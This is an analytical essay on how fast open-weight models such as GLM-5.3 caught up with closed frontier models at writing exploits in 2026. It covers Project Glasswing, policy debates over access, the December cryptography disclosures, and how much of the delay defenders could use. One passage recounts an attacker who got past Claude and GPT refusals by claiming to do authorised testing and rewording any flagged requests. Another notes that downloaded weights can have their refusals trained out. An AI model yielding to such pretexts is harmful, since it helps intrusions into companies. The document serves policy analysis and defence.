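By December 2026, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, both on ExploitBench and in Anthropic's tests. These results do not show that it could match Mythos Preview in long attacks or general software work. A near match in under five months is at the early end of AISI's range, so the sudden improvement in April gave defenders little extra time.

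Downloadable models can be dangerous without matching the best closed ones. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to write exploits for the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim needed to click only once.

Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highest overall among open-weight models in December, but it may not be the best of them at hacking. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Because developers can deliberately weaken a model in one area, a general index can give the wrong date for when open-weight models reach a particular dangerous capability.

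### What runs at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single gaming card trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion weights, released in late July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index at the time. The first closed model in Epoch AI's data to reach that level was OpenAI's o3-mini, six months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

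The open-weight models that came closest to the leaders in 2026 were far too big for one 32-gigabyte gaming card. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The table shows how many of these cards, at $2,500 each, it would take to hold each model.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Gaming cards | Cost of the cards |
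|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion weights, half a byte each | 20 GB | 1 | $2,500 |
| GLM-5.3, minimum | 217 GB | 7 | $17,500 |
| Kimi K3, half a byte per weight | 1,400 GB | 44 | $110,000 |

These costs exclude the computers that hold the cards and the extra memory a model needs while running. The smallest version of GLM-5.3 is also probably less capable than the one testers scored, because heavy compression loses information. Still, a wealthy hobbyist or a small criminal group could afford seven cards, so for them frontier capabilities reached home hardware almost as soon as they reached open weights.

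Renting is much cheaper for occasional use. Three machines with eight H100s each have 1,920 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold Kimi K3. At about $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $72 an hour.

Someone with a single gaming card will have to wait longer. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months would put a match for Mythos Preview on one card between October 2026 and April 2027. Ahmad Osman's forecast of about 18 months for GLM-5.2, which is much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, points to around the end of 2027. The later date is more believable for hacking, because writing an exploit can take hours of work and Epoch AI's estimate relied mainly on short questions and answers, which small models handle better than long tasks.

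## 2025–2026: What governments and laboratories have done with the delay

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 143 days before Z.ai published an open-weight model that nearly matched its hacking skill. In the meantime, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But the software's owners also have to install the fixes, which many factories and utilities do only every few months. In December 2026, after their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government, kept the details secret and began replacing their own encryption.

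### Limiting the spread or preparing for it

In a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. As Toner summarises their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of any model that could do great harm, and the models would refuse to help with attacks.

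Toner accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to release an engineered virus or shut down a power grid, that some people would certainly try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to deny people access indefinitely.

Her objection depends on what the controls are meant to do. A government that wants to track the best model in existence can watch a handful of very large computing clusters, because the cost of training the best model keeps rising. Denying people one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, is much harder. As in her uranium example, officials would have to watch more and more people, and the controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

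Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that even a temporary barrier saves lives. Toner partly agrees, and supports limited delays. When she presses other advocates of nonproliferation, she finds that many want only a delay of a year or two before open release, or better protection against Chinese theft, so that defenders can prepare. She disagrees with people who argue for permanent control and so, in effect, for permanent surveillance.

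Refusals don't always stop attackers. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Security researchers obtained his working files. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing, and reworded anything they objected to. Real security testers make the same requests, so a model can't distinguish an attacker from a tester without information about who is asking.

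Newer safeguards may be better. Fasano and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Claude, found that the simple tricks that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against the protected Claude models. However, safeguards on closed models matter less once an open-weight model can do the same work.

Toner would rather use the time to prepare. For hacking, she suggests training the companies that run power and water systems, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. She also wants more trials that measure how much models help novices, because an earlier warning lengthens the buffer just as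 a later release does.

Toner herself raises the most serious problem with this plan, which is that the buffer may be too short or the work too hard. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She answers that preparing is still a better use of effort than restricting access. That may well be true, but it doesn't mean there will be enough time. Her argument also covers only people misusing AI. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that act against their makers.

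### Resilience and the case for open weights

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, are also wary of giving governments extraordinary powers. They argue that strict limits on who may have advanced AI would leave it with a few companies, so that one failure or bad decision could affect everybody. They also think defences outside the model usually work better than those built into it. A model asked to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice cannot detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but a mail filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

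Resilience works well against malicious email but less well against biological viruses. A company can update a mail filter overnight, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and a single release of a virus could start a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that disease monitoring and stockpiles would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money is well spent even if the AI threat never materializes. Surveillance to catch attackers has drawbacks from the first day, even if nobody is planning an attack. That is a good reason to build resilience first, but it doesn't rule out a short delay in releasing models that could help make a weapon.

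Supporters of open weights add that people defending computer systems need strong models too. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in the AI newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, argued that organisations could adapt open models to harden their own systems, and that the world should not have to rely on one private company to judge the security of its infrastructure. It added that a country that banned open models would only lose influence over them, because another country would build them.

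The newsletter also predicted that cost would limit the danger. It estimated that a model like Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 H100s, at around $10,000 a day. That prediction soon proved wrong. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, less than a tenth of that estimate, and its smallest version fits on seven gaming cards.

The point about defence has held up better. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's count, the model found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, including one in code written forty years ago. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code. A small company that Anthropic would not have invited into Glasswing can now search for flaws itself.

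Attackers can also use open models, and they need only one unfixed flaw. The defender's advantage is that a software company can search its code before selling it, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. Open models therefore probably help most where updates reach users quickly, and do most harm where updates are slow or never come. Interconnects concedes that hacking is a more tangible danger than the ones people feared from GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that it might be a point beyond which releasing weights is morally grey. Although it defends open weights, it also calls a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing". The dispute is therefore over how much force a government should use to extend that delay.

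### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, describes the launch partners as mostly large technology firms, including the makers of major operating systems. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised participants $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which companies build into their products and volunteers often maintain. Outsiders did not know all the participants, so they could not tell how much of the $100 million in credits would reach these volunteers.

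The search for flaws went very well. For most of 2025, reports of flaws found by AI came in single or double digits. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 in open-source software. Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants later found more than 10,000 in critical software.

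That is the number of flaws discovered, not the number fixed. After a discovery, the software's developer has to write and release a patch, and then every owner has to install it. Owners need to do so quickly, because attackers can study the patch to work out what the flaw was. IAPS cites an estimate that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The latest figure may be too low, because the average includes only flaws that have been exploited, and some of those disclosed in 2026 may not be exploited until later. But many owners could not install a patch in time even if the average were 20 days.

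Owners who run physical equipment tend to be the slowest to install patches. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations with industrial control systems, only 15 percent installed patches at least monthly. In most industries, the usual interval was three months or longer. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many feared having to stop their operations. Some of the equipment is so old that its makers no longer issue patches, so a flaw remains until someone replaces the machine.

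Glasswing seems to have done least for these owners. IAPS found no sign that it included the big makers of industrial equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. For volunteers who maintain open-source software, the problem was cost. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, and few independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars to report a flaw for little or no reward. In June, OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source software, with the security firm Trail of Bits.

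This supports Commey's argument that withholding a model can delay a poorly funded defender more than a capable attacker. Still, an open release in April probably would not have been better for a hospital or a water company. They would have had the same trouble installing patches, and attackers would have had the model from the first day. Glasswing's head start probably helped people whose browsers and phones update automatically the most.

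The head start was also shorter than IAPS expected. IAPS put Chinese models about seven months behind and forecast that they would match Mythos Preview by November 2026 "or sooner". GLM-5.3 came close by the end of August, so anyone who had planned on seven months got less than five.

### Z.ai's two weeks and the White House accord

In the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai gave trusted partners early access to the model, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Z.ai wrote in its description of the model, quoted by Cornelißen, that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in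 Cyber Defence* (2026).

Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor what the model does, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them, and can often train out the refusals. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the licence requires a security review only when an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model to others as a service. That could affect a large cloud company, but criminals would ignore the licence. The lasting benefit of Z.ai's caution was therefore mostly the two-week delay, compared with the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2, a far less dangerous model.

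The American government also relied on companies' goodwill. On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities": Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised independent audits and internal controls, including monitoring of what their models can do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

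The accord could do little about open-weight models, whatever its exact terms. Meta, which has released many such models, could apply its promises by testing a model before publishing it, but it has no way to monitor the copies afterwards. More importantly, the developers of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, and none of them signed. The accord may give governments earlier warning, because it covers the companies whose models first reach a dangerous ability, but it does not slow the companies that release open-weight models with the same ability.

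### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

Web encryption relies mainly on RSA and *elliptic-curve cryptography*, which adapts Diffie and Hellman's key exchange to points on a curve and so allows much shorter keys. A large quantum computer could break both, so the American standards agency NIST has approved *post-quantum* replacements based on different mathematics. Nobody has yet built such a computer, and organisations expected to have years to switch.

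Two separate announcements then caused a week of confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. It had first shown the work to the government and to a group of outside cryptographers, who judged it interesting but no threat to systems in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

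The second announcement came on 2 December, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office stated that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries, still unpublished, affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call.

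The agencies did not name the cryptography or explain how badly the discoveries weakened it, and people began to guess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company knew about the problem, which he called "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details yet (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

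On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed they were the source. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's published attack. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They also promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and the most critical ones sooner.

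Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, called the discovery new and valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' clues about which cryptography is affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda looked at which methods the NSA told its users to remove, and inferred that someone may have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs only an ordinary computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers call a method broken if any attack on it needs less computation than the design promised, even if the attack still needs far too much to be practical. None of this is confirmed. The NSA did not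 say in its guidance that any of the methods has been weakened, and none is currently approved for national security systems, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*.

Soghoian, a privacy researcher, objects to the secrecy. The experts who know the details have promised to stay silent, NIST's only statement named no algorithms, and frightened organisations may rush changes that bring down important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew. The agency once helped keep differential cryptanalysis secret for years because it was useful for intelligence. If it had found these weaknesses earlier and told people, the switch could have been slower and cheaper. Only people with access to classified records can answer him, but the question will remain as long as the NSA both protects codes and breaks them.

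His complaint is more convincing about the names of the algorithms than about the method of attack. An organisation can replace its encryption without knowing how an attack works, but it needs to know which systems to replace first. Naming the algorithm would have told rivals where to look, but Valsorda had a plausible guess within two days, so keeping the name secret probably gained little.

### How long the secret might last

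GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography lasted a few years because outsiders had to think of the idea themselves. A rival in December 2026 has a better starting point because the announcement revealed that a weakness exists and that an AI model can find it, much as Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible.

Two separate discoveries also suggest that the work does not depend on one person's brilliance or one company's secret method, and that another laboratory with a similarly strong model would have a fair chance of succeeding. For illustration, if such a laboratory needs a year on average and four more reach that level, the average wait until the next discovery is three months, because the chances add up as they do in Commey's model. Two cases can mislead, however, because other laboratories may have tried and failed without reporting it. The two companies also have not said that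 they found the same weakness. If they found different ones, each secret might last longer, but there would probably be more weaknesses left to find.

In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If the discoveries date from about September, a Chinese laboratory might make them between March and June 2027. It could take longer, because unreleased American models may be further ahead than that and the laboratory would have to look in the right place. Still, the two companies' deadline of mid-2027 would make sense if they expected to lose the secret within a year. They allude to this risk in their statement, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs."

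The rest of the world is on a slower schedule. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for American national security systems must use post-quantum encryption. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on the transition. Otto reports that it brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report instead that agencies have until 2035 to finish, but that the most important systems must use the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. NIST promised a faster timetable in its statement of 3 December. Google had already set itself a target of 2029.

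Some equipment bought today may be impossible to upgrade, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. The NSA believes that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to read later. New encryption cannot protect a message that someone has already copied. If a message must stay secret for ten years, the sender must switch to the new encryption ten years before the attack becomes practical.

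### How much of the delay people could use

A lag of 143 days did not give everyone 143 days to act. First someone has to notice the new capability, and then people have to agree what to do:

usable time = lag − time to notice − time to agree a response

The lag for exploit writing at about Mythos Preview's level was 143 days, from 7 April to 28 August. Anthropic announced the ability on the first day, so others knew of it immediately. Glasswing's partners could start work that day, which gave them nearly the full 143 days.

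Other organisations had less. There were official warnings in April, but the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) did not issue their joint call to action until late June, about 77 days after the announcement. Taking that as the agreed response gives

usable time = 143 − 0 − 77 = 66 days

The figure of 66 days is only a reasonable middle case, because a careful company could have started earlier and a slow one will have started later. The table compares this figure with how long different responses take.

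| Response | Time it takes | Within 66 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Install released patches, monthly schedule | up to 1 month | Yes |
| Install released patches, quarterly schedule | up to 3 months | Not always |
| Reach the voluntary White House accord | 175 days after Mythos Preview's announcement | No |
| Replace encryption at Anthropic and OpenAI | about 7 months from their statement | No |
| Replace encryption in the most important US government systems | 4 to 5 years from the June 2026 order | No |
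| Pass a law such as the EU's AI Act | 39 months from proposal to entry into force | No |

A factory that installs patches every 91 days has about a 73 percent chance (66 ÷ 91) of patching in any given 66-day period. More than a quarter of such factories would therefore have installed nothing between the call to action and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, unless they broke their routine. The others would have installed only the patches that developers had finished by the day they patched.

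Replacing encryption would not have stopped anyone from using GLM-5.3, but the encryption rows show that a delay of a few months is enough only for work that has already begun. Anthropic and OpenAI can aim for mid-2027 because NIST had already chosen the new standards. A government that had to design them first would need years more. Laws also take years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. A legislature that starts work only when a capability appears will not finish before it spreads, but legislatures can pass laws beforehand that let officials act quickly.

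A change in the lag changes the usable time by a larger proportion, because the time spent agreeing a response stays the same. Z.ai's two-week pause extended the lag from 129 days to 143 and the usable time from 52 days to 66, an increase of about a quarter in usable time. If the next such capability takes 100 days to reach open weights and governments again need 77 to respond, the lag will fall by 30 percent but the usable time will fall by 65 percent, to 23 days. Agreeing the response in advance would help more than any pause a developer has yet offered. With a plan that took two weeks to put into effect, organisations would have had 129 usable days in 2026 instead of 66.

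The sum also depends heavily on the leading laboratory's honesty. On 17 September, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, which it found to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos Preview and that assessment had been the first public warning, the warning would have come 20 days after anyone could download GLM-5.3's weights.
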